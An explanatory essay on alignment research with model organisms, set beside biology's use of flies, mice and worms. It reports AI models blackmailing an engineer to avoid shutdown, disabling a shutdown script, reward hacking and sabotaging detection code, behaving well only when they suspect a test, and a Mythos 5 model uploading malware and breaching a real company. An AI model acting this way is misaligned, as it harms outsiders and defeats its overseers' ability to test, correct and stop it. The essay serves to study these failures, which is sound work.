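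Zhang and colleagues also found that a model could answer some questions badly and others normally, and that its activations before the fine-tuning partly predicted which ones it would answer badly. So the flaw comes partly from the new data and partly from what the model had already learned, and the same fine-tuning may cause different misbehaviour in a different model.

This flaw turned out to be surprisingly easy to fix. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred examples of good answers were enough to realign a model that had it. That is encouraging, but such flaws may be easy to remove because researchers have only just introduced them.

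### Misalignment from realistic training

Few developers would deliberately train a model on bad medical advice, but many use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and training favours whatever scored well. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model given a programming task might make the testing program report success without running the tests.

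In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of whether learning to cheat at programming tasks could have wider effects on a model. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at such tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew had loopholes. The model learned to cheat, and its scores on tests of unrelated misbehaviour got worse at about the same time.

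In one test, the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking. In 12 per cent of attempts, it weakened the code instead, though nobody had trained it to do that.

The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using conversations with users. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked through a task with tools. A wider range of safety training helped, and so did preventing the cheating.

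A stranger remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated at almost every opportunity, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This fits Betley's result with the security class. In both cases the model learned the bad action, but it misbehaved much less in other ways when the action had an innocent explanation.

The experiment is more realistic than one with bad medical advice, because the misalignment was a side effect of training on real tasks. It falls between the second and third rows of the table above. But the researchers supplied the documents about cheating and chose tasks where cheating was possible, so the 12 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often an ordinary training run would go wrong.

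### An audit with a known answer

Model organisms also let researchers test how well auditors can find a flaw. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, the program that grades a language model's answers during training.

They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Next they trained it on conversations in which an assistant exploited most of these biases, and then trained it not to reveal what it was doing. To check that the model had the objective, they tested it on the biases left out of the conversations. The model exploited those too, although it had only read about them, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors in the conversations.

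Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, knowing only that something was. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

With only four teams, the result can't show which method works best, but it suggests that access matters a great deal. The game was also easier than a real audit in one way, because the training data included documents that described the biases, and a team that found the right documents had most of the answer. No such documents would exist for a flaw that developed by accident.

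More recent methods depend less on the data. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tried this on model organisms with several kinds of planted flaws, including emergent misalignment, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. The method requires a copy of the model from before it acquired the flaw. Developers have earlier versions of their own models, but they may not know which versions are free of flaws.

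### Good behaviour and the reasons for it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to remove a flaw that nobody had introduced on purpose. In 2025, Anthropic had tested models from several companies in fictional workplaces where they could use tools, such as email, without supervision. Some, including Claude 4 models, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

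Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's safety training had a gap. Nearly all of the training had consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough while people mainly used Claude to chat. In an unfamiliar situation, the model relied on what it had learned from its original training text, which included science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. MacDiarmid's team had found a similar gap in their model organism, where safety training in conversation did not carry over to work with tools.

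The researchers compared several kinds of extra training for Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime when it had the chance:

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
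| More examples with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The examples behind the second row hardly helped, even though the AI in them always resisted the temptation. Adding the reasons helped much more. The advice in the last row worked just as well with a small fraction of the text, even though the AI in those conversations faced no dilemma and used no tools. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it should behave and why. When the researchers left out that revision, the rate rose to 19 per cent.

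The models in the last two rows have the same score, so a developer who looked only at the test would have judged them equally safe. Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit with situations unlike the test. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues called training on cases like the test risky because it removes the warning sign and leaves most of the problem.

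Anthropic had already trained a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on scenarios like the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations very different from its training scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with the broader training.

The study also drew on the auditing experiment, in which Marks and colleagues had found that training a model on documents about a whole character, then on examples of only some of its traits, could bring out the rest. Marks and colleagues used this method to plant a flaw, while Kutasov and colleagues used it to teach good behaviour by training Claude on documents about its constitution and stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In related work, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026)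 report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents about their intended values.

These results are more hopeful than Anthropic's later assessment. Lindsey, an interpretability researcher there, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had also found that only some training carried over. But Lindsey wrote seven months later, when Anthropic was already using the better methods, so those methods had evidently not solved the problem.

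There is also some evidence on the other side. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train away ten flaws, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, public tests already existed for all ten flaws, and the agents could measure their progress at every step, which would not be possible for a flaw that nobody has anticipated.

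### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

The main criticism of model organisms is that a planted flaw may differ from one that develops on its own. Hubinger and colleagues raised it themselves in 2023 and called it a real risk. For example, a remedy that works on a model instructed to misbehave may fail on one that acquired a bad goal during its original training. They suggested planting the same flaw in several ways and trusting only the lessons that held for all of them.

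Evidence now suggests that planted flaws can be unusually easy to detect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites a finding by Julian Minder and colleagues that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. They compared the activations of fine-tuned models with those of the originals on the first few words of such text. When they amplified the difference and added it back to the model, it produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data.

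An auditing method that succeeds on a narrowly fine-tuned model may be detecting a mark left by the fine-tuning, which a natural flaw might not produce. Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed much of this mark, so researchers can make their model organisms more realistic. But success rates from audits of narrowly trained models are probably higher than they would be for natural flaws.

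Natural flaws can also be harder to trace to a cause. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied three traits that a version of Google's Gemini had and other models lacked: it expressed negative emotions, got confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's scenario, which they called highly contrived. Nobody had planted these traits. The model had learned from answers written by a teacher model, so the obvious remedy was to delete the answers that showed the trait, but this worked surprisingly badly.

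For date confusion and blackmail, Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts where the trait disappeared if a different teacher answered them, but remained if the prompts were removed. Perhaps the remaining data still carried the trait and the new answers counteracted it, but Engels and Nanda did not know which features of the data were responsible. In Betley's experiment, the researchers knew the cause because they had put it there. Knowing the cause makes model organisms convenient to study, but it also removes one of the hardest parts of the real problem, which is finding the cause.

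Model organisms have done better as a guide to how training generalises. Training on Betley's insecure code did no wider harm when the user had a good reason to want the code. MacDiarmid's model became much less misaligned when it had permission to cheat. Kutasov's team then studied a flaw that nobody had planted, and found that examples of good behaviour worked far better when they included the reasons for it. The experiments used different models, flaws and training methods, so together they come close to the kind of repeated lesson that Hubinger and colleagues hoped for. But giving a reason is different from giving permission, and nobody has shown that one mechanism explains all three results.

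### The comparison with ape language

A different criticism is that researchers read too much into a model's behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), written at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares recent research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach human language to apes. A model is scheming when it secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. The paper does not object to model organisms as such, but some of its criticisms also apply to work that uses them.

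The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. He recorded Nim's sessions and counted the signs Nim made. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs that repeatedly asked for an orange and had no grammar. After Terrace published this, funding for the field collapsed.

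Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the research on scheming. It relied on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions, had no clear theory of what would count as evidence, and described models in terms of beliefs and intentions. In one study, models gave wrong answers about dangerous subjects after researchers instructed or trained them to do so, which is consistent with the simpler explanation that models tend to do what people tell them. In another kind of study, a model receives two conflicting goals and sometimes follows the one it shouldn't. Summerfield and colleagues suggested testing the same conflict with a choice of desserts. If the model is just as inconsistent, the original result seems frightening largely because of the scenario used.

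The first point is a fair criticism of the least realistic organisms, where researchers trained in the behaviour they report. It is weaker when the behaviour goes beyond the training. Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code, and it then recommended enslaving humanity. They used control conditions to show what made the difference. Summerfield and colleagues themselves praised that paper for carefully testing when the effect generalises.

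They also discussed some objections to their argument. One is that AI models, unlike apes, are getting more capable every few months. They conceded this and accepted that researchers may sometimes have to publish before running every control. Another is that even weak evidence should count when the possible harm is catastrophic. They answered that the seriousness of a danger should not change how people judge the evidence for it, and that unreliable claims would damage the whole field's credibility.

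Later research on blackmail partly supports their comparison of a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster without being one. Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that Claude had treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go, but they still regarded this as a serious failure of alignment. A model with access to a company's email can send real threats even if it is only playing a role.

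## The case against relying on simple systems in alignment

In Anthropic's tests, Claude models blackmailed an engineer although nobody had deliberately trained them to do so. As frontier models show more of this kind of behaviour on their own, researchers have less need to build simpler models that imitate it. Some critics therefore want to study the most capable models directly. Others doubt that researchers can learn enough even from today's most capable models, because they expect the most dangerous tendencies to appear only in a system capable enough to act on them.

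### Studying the best models directly

Neel Nanda's account of modular addition is one of the most complete explanations of a neural network, so his change of mind carries some weight. In July 2025 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability's most ambitious aim, fully reverse-engineering a model, was probably dead. He had once thought the field had a "low chance of incredibly big deal", and now saw a "high chance of medium big deal". Even if researchers understood 90 per cent of a model, any deception could be in the rest. Nanda hoped instead to combine several imperfect safeguards.

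That December his team explained its new approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Progress towards complete reverse-engineering had disappointed the team, and most existing techniques worked poorly on models that reason at length and use tools. Those models had also begun to do things that safety researchers had only theorised about.

The team recommends that researchers start with a specific problem whose solution would help make advanced AI safe, choose a measurable task that stands in for that problem on a current model, and try the simplest methods first.

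The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's usual alignment tests had found no misbehaviour at all, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition by steering. In its basic form, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, one that suggests a test and one that suggests ordinary use, and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. This gives a direction v. During the real test, the researcher replaces the activations a with

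a − kv

where k sets the strength. With a direction that came from a single pair of prompts, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the years of work that had gone into them.

Sometimes even steering is unnecessary. Google DeepMind's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that the model saw the shutdown as conflicting with its task. When the prompt stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This explanation may not cover every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

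The team leaves toy models, very small language models and model organisms off its list of good places to explore freely, because it is too easy to spend months on quirks that won't generalise. It still accepts projects that use them if the projects have a convincing purpose and test. For example, the team praised the audit of a model with a hidden objective because the researchers knew the right answer. It was less keen on attempts to build an all-purpose imitation of a future misaligned model.

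Etzioni had given similar advice when he told AI researchers to skip robots and work in software that people already used. The Google DeepMind team has dropped Brooks's preference for simple creatures but kept his rule about testing, because it shares his fear that researchers can easily fool themselves. Brooks wanted complete robots in real rooms so that builders could not skip the hard problems, and the team wants measurable tasks.

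Success on a measurable task can be misleading. The team points out that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a test but miss a model that deceives more carefully. A commenter objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did.

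Future AI could also differ greatly from today's language models. The team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to them, but suggests that anyone who disagrees could work on topics that have stayed relevant across several designs, such as superposition. Much of that idea's precision comes from a toy model, and within a year Cammarata was disputing how much it explains.

### Transistors and programs

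A more general objection is that even understanding every neuron in a model might reveal little about its goals. Someone who knows exactly how transistors work still can't tell what program a computer is running, and the same program can run on quite different transistors. A model's goals may relate to its neurons in the same way.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording simulated an old processor running three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Some transistors were necessary for Donkey Kong but not for the other games. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might have concluded that these transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong, but they only performed simple operations that the other games could do without.

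Neural networks differ from computers in a way that weakens the comparison. Engineers designed computers so that programmers could ignore the transistors. Nobody designed a neural network with such a separation, so what it does overall may depend on details lower down. (It may also contain nothing as tidy as a program.)

Interpretability researchers also try to work up from the lower level. Nanda and colleagues started with a network's weights and ended with a description of its program as rotations around a circle.

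Experiments can connect the levels too. In activation patching, which Nanda described to Wiblin, researchers ask a model what sport Michael Jordan plays, then what sport Babe Ruth plays. They copy the activations of one part of the network from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the information that matters to the answer.

Such experiments can still mislead. One research group altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the stored fact seemed to have been replaced. But other researchers found that if someone mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, a model altered in this way could answer "Rome". Nanda thinks the change overrode the old fact without removing it. A developer who believed that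 this method had deleted knowledge of biological weapons would be seriously mistaken.

Researchers discovered this mistake by asking the whole model questions. The objection is therefore a good reason to check low-level explanations against a model's behaviour, but not to ignore the lower level. It is a stronger objection to toy models. A network that stores five made-up features can't deceive anyone, so researchers can't use it to test whether an explanation of neurons helps to explain deception.

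### A test that nobody can repeat

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers must make a superhuman AI safe on the first real attempt, because such a system could prevent anyone from correcting it. They would therefore not be satisfied with studying frontier models either.

They argue that AI training rewards certain behaviour, but nobody chooses the preferences that produce it, and those preferences may lead to very different behaviour once a system has new options. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost none. Someone who had watched early humans eat fruit would have had trouble predicting the invention of sucralose.

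A system that cannot defeat its developers might cooperate whatever its preferences are, because cooperation is its best option. Its good behaviour would then reveal little about what it would do if it could win. Toy models, model organisms and today's frontier models are all too weak to defeat their developers. Any method that researchers develop on them has to work on systems that are strong enough to do so, where a failure would be permanent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

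Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He agreed that people might get only one attempt at the critical moment, but argued that they could still learn from earlier failures. The space probe partly supports him. Sojourner, the first rover to operate on Mars, worked because engineers had tested its parts and methods on Earth. But an AI model, unlike a rover, might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

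In a 2025 review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that its argument depends on a sudden jump in capability, which it does too little to establish. Even gradual progress would produce a first system that could win, but researchers could test their methods beforehand on a system only slightly weaker. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much the last safe system will differ from the first dangerous one.

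In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano wrote that nothing conceptually surprising needs to change between a model that, to get a reward, hacks into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one that would try to take over the US government, and that developers would only have to scale up similar behaviour to more capable models. If he is right, models already show the important property and lack only the ability to carry out a takeover.

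This did not reassure him. He put the chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20 to 30 per cent, and doubted that seeing them fail would suggest how to fix them. He also described a failure that would be hard to detect, in which a model that had acquired an ambitious long-term goal might try to get developers to use it as widely as possible by doing whatever made it look aligned. Further training could reward this behaviour and make the model more capable without correcting its goal.

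Christiano's remedy is to explain a model well enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. At present, researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but they can't calculate that rate from the model's weights. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how often models cheated in cybersecurity evaluations and, according to The Decoder, found no clear link between capability and cheating. Training methods made a substantial difference, which suggests that developers have some control over such behaviour. But Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with what a model would do when it could not be stopped, and none of the models tested was in that position.

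### What happened in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a target computer. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

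The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository most programmers use to install Python software. It needed an email address to register. After failing to find a way to pay for a phone number, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security company's database.

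The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic restarted it from several points in the record and changed the evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that received the same computer output without the earlier record were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

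Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a related case in which the institute had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

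These incidents support the case for studying frontier models. The runs Anthropic investigated each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and a small model could not have kept up such an attack. Anthropic's audits before release also failed to predict the behaviour. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules.

Anthropic was able to run a controlled experiment even on a model of this size. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with more tasks that rewarded stopping at a legitimate obstacle. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, this version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version and 5.2 for the copy it started from. Few people outside the company could have done this, because it required both the half-trained model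 and the training tasks.

A deliberately flawed model also provided evidence about a possible cause of the problem that ordinary models had revealed. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an attack that OpenAI's models had made on Hugging Face in a separate incident. None of the eight normally trained Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to exploit loopholes in its tasks did so in 38 per cent of runs. Anthropic suspects, but has not confirmed, that learning to exploit loopholes also explains much of the difference between its models in other tests.

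The incidents partly support Christiano's view that the relevant behaviour appears early. Mythos 5 harmed outsiders while pursuing its task, long before any model could have taken over a government. But Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether researchers would notice the hidden long-term aims that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The incidents also show that audits can fail over a much smaller gap than the one in the book, since these audits failed when the models met a kind of exercise that nobody had tried.

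### Models that suspect a test

When Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. Because the situation was simulated, researchers could not be sure how the same models would treat real people.

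It is now very common for models to suspect that they are being evaluated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's pre-release tests of models. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of the runs of one test. A model may consider this possibility without believing it, and may believe it without changing its behaviour.

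Researchers also cannot always tell from what a model writes whether it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions.

The evidence about how suspicion affects behaviour is mixed:

| Source | What the researchers compared | Result |
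|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, on Anthropic's audit | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without steering against test awareness | Misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8% with steering |
| peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* | Claude Fable 5.2 with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour | Cheating fell from 34% to 7% with the line |
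| The same post | The earlier Fable 5.1 with and without the line | Cheating fell only from 57% to 53% |
| Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* | Six models in safety tests and in comparable real use | All did worse in the tests |

Hsu and Arnesen, who work at OpenAI, also found that telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference to the results. Telling it the correct purpose of the test, or an incorrect one, changed the results substantially in opposite directions. The single line that had such a large effect on Fable 5.2 hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may explain the effect. peralice tried the line in only one environment and called the work tentative.

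Test awareness can therefore make a model look either better or worse than it is. Looking better is more dangerous, because it weakens the evidence that a developer would most like to rely on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a flaw that would show in 30 per cent of realistic situations. The model then passes 20 tests.

If a model has a 20 per cent chance of having a flaw that makes it misbehave in 30 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise, the value of 20 tests depends on how many it would recognise. A flawed model that can't recognise tests would pass all 20 less than once in a thousand times (0.7²⁰), so passing them all lowers the chance of a flaw to about 0.02 per cent. If a flawed model would recognise 90 per cent of the tests and behave well in those, it would misbehave in only 3 per cent of tests and pass all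 20 more than half the time (0.97²⁰). Passing would then lower the chance of a flaw only to about 12 per cent. If the model could recognise every test, the chance would remain at 20 per cent, and more tests of the same kind would not help.

Frontier models seem the most likely to react to a test, which weakens the case for studying only them. Steering may help, but nobody knows whether 8 per cent was the correct figure for Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's team noted that the steering direction might have contained ideas related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The team didn't think this had happened, but nobody could check the result against the model's true rate.

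Researchers can check whether a method works by testing it on a flaw they planted. Tim Hua and colleagues trained an open language model to write Python code in one style when it recognised an evaluation and in another when it treated the prompt as real use. Because they had chosen the behaviour, they knew which style the model should use when it did not detect a test. Steering made it use that style even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with evaluations. The researchers had taken the steering direction from the model before this training, so the direction could not simply have contained the planted behaviour.

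A frontier model may recognise tests from many subtle cues, so this success doesn't guarantee that steering will work on one. A failure would have been more informative, because developers have little reason to trust a method to find unknown flaws if it can't reveal one that researchers planted.

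## When a simple system tells us about a more complex one

Researchers who test steering on a planted flaw and hope it will carry over to a frontier model are in a similar position to biologists who test a drug on mice. Biologists have drawn conclusions about one species from another for more than a century, and philosophers of science have studied what made some of those conclusions reliable.

### Why flies and mice tell us about people

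In the 1910s Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Columbia University used fruit flies to work out how chromosomes carry inherited traits. The group applied its findings to moths, cats, pigeons and several plants. Levy and Currie, in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, argue that shared descent justifies extending results from one species to others in this way. Flies and cats have a common ancestor, and evolution seldom changes a mechanism as basic as inheritance. A fly can therefore represent a much larger group, even if nobody has compared it with every other member. The argument is weaker for less basic features, and biologists often avoid specifying how far a result extends.

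Levy and Currie contrast specimens with theoretical models, which scientists construct to resemble something. Their example comes from the Adriatic Sea, where fishing nearly stopped during the First World War. Afterwards predators made up a larger share of the fish than before. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with two equations, in which x is the number of prey and y the number of predators:

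dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = caxy − my

Prey multiply at rate r, and a measures how easily predators catch them. Predators turn their catch into offspring at rate c and die at rate m. The prey population rises and falls around m/(ca), and the predator population around r/a. Fishing that removes a share f of both lowers r to r − f and raises m to m + f, which raises the prey level and lowers the predator level. When fishing stops, the predators gain, as they did in the Adriatic.

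Volterra's equations share no ancestry with the fish they describe, so they explain the fish only if he included the features that matter. A constructed model can also match an observation for the wrong reason. For example, the toy model of superposition matched the mixed neurons in InceptionV1, but Cammarata later traced those neurons to a different cause.

Extrapolation can also fail between species that share descent. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the drug TGN1412, which activates immune cells through a receptor on their surface. The outer part of this receptor is identical in monkeys and people, and monkeys tolerated the drug well. Six volunteers then received one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe for monkeys, and their immune systems reacted catastrophically, probably because the human cells behind the reaction carry the receptor and the equivalent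 monkey cells lack it. People also have the mechanism that researchers had studied in monkeys, but they have another with a much stronger effect.

A misleading result in rats nearly ended the development of statins, now a common treatment for high cholesterol. The first statin, compactin, had almost no effect on cholesterol in rats, and the company developing it largely gave up. Akira Endo, who had discovered the drug with his colleagues, found that rats compensate by making more of the enzyme it blocks. Compactin worked well in dogs and monkeys.

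### The extrapolator's circle

Before relying on an animal, researchers can check that a mechanism works the same way in people, but a full check requires the knowledge they hoped to get from the animal. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. Researchers have to know enough about the target to tell whether a simpler system is a good guide to it, and by then they may no longer need the simpler system.

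Steel's proposed solution is to compare only some of the steps between cause and effect, a method he calls comparative process tracing. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, illustrates the method with aflatoxins, poisons that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get cancer more often, but something else might explain that, and it would be unethical to poison people to find out.

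Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The body first converts it into other substances, in a similar way in all three, and then neutralises those substances. Mice do this second step extremely well, but rats and people do not. What remains can bind to DNA and cause a particular mutation, which researchers found in living rats and in human cells in a dish. They could therefore conclude that the rat was a better guide to humans than the mouse without observing the whole process in a living person.

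With this method, researchers don't have to compare every step. Suppose A causes B, B causes C, and C causes D. If any important difference at B or C must also show up at D, they only need to compare D. This fails if the cause can also reach the outcome by another route. Comparing the receptor alone could not have revealed the danger of TGN1412, because the receptor was the same but the cells that had it differed.

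In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi doubts that comparative process tracing will help much with typical questions in economics and public policy, because social systems have less stable mechanisms and a policy can change the system it was meant to improve. Trott retells Steel's example of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. At first, both rich and poor villagers benefited. But landowners now had to harvest quickly before the next planting, so they rented machines, and poorer villagers lost wages.

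Alignment training may have the same problem, since it changes the model researchers have just studied. A detector that finds deception before training could miss any that remains afterwards, so researchers would have to test it again on the changed model.

Researchers can also depend less on any one animal by repeating an experiment in many species. In 1913 a researcher reported that feeding cholesterol to rabbits damaged their arteries. Others later found the same effect in several other species, though not in rats or dogs. An effect that appears in very different animals probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one of them, and the exceptions are a reason to look for a mechanism that blocks it.

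Alignment researchers can similarly repeat an experiment on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. However, these models have similar designs and have probably learned from much of the same text. Matching results across them are likely to be weaker evidence than matching results in a rabbit and a monkey, because the models may share a peculiarity.

### What the worm's wiring left out

The worm *C. elegans* is a test of how much a nearly complete description of a simple system can explain. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published a map of the connections among its 302 neurons. Forty years later, no simulation reliably predicts what the whole animal will do.

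Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* recounts several attempts to do this. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University had a simulated worm that responded to a poke on the head, but a learning program had chosen the worm's electrical properties to produce that response. A larger project, OpenWorm, began in 2011. That year David Dalrymple, who was working on a rival project at MIT, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020, but he abandoned his project in 2012.

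The main difficulty was that the map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect each other, when each one fires, or how learning changes them. For decades, researchers had to measure these properties with electrodes, about three neurons at a time. Microscopes can now record activity throughout a living worm's brain, and Asterisk argues that this finally makes an accurate simulation feasible. But The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* describes the existing datasets as too small for a model of the whole worm.

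Newer simulations include much more detail. According to Peking University, BAAIWorm combines a detailed model of all 302 neurons with a simulated body and surroundings. OpenWorm's *Modeling Phase Roadmap* lists the project's core simulation as working, but places a complete, experimentally validated worm six phases later. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *how far are we from human brain simulation* suggested that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years.

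In October 2024, a large consortium published a map of more than 140,000 fruit fly neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a very simple simulation. They gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection from the map, multiplied by one constant that they found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the simulation correctly predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. Wiring alone can therefore explain some reflexes, perhaps because it varies little from fly to fly.

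In 2026 a new wiring map added the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, and people online soon posted demonstrations of simulated flies playing video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations and found that most did not simulate the whole path from sensing to movement. The maker of one said it had learned a single piece of music and couldn't play others. Mineault wrote that getting the complete loop to work with the real wiring was still a research problem. Scientists still can't fully simulate an insect whose wiring they know, decades after Brooks's two-year target for insect-level robots.

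A simulated hybrid of worm and fly shows how easily such demonstrations can mislead. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation of the worm's neurons to a simulated fly's body. They randomly mixed signals from 148 sensors in the body and fed them into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. A separate network took the activity of the worm's motor neurons as input and controlled 42 joints in the fly's legs. The team trained this network to imitate the movements of real flies but left the worm's wiring unchanged.

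The hybrid walked very realistically, but a worm has no legs, so its wiring can't explain how flies walk. The trained network had learned to use whatever signals it received, and Brunton and colleagues thought a randomly wired network would have served just as well. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) tested that idea on other tasks. Randomly rewired networks of the same size often did better than the worm's own wiring, although the results depended heavily on how the networks were set up.

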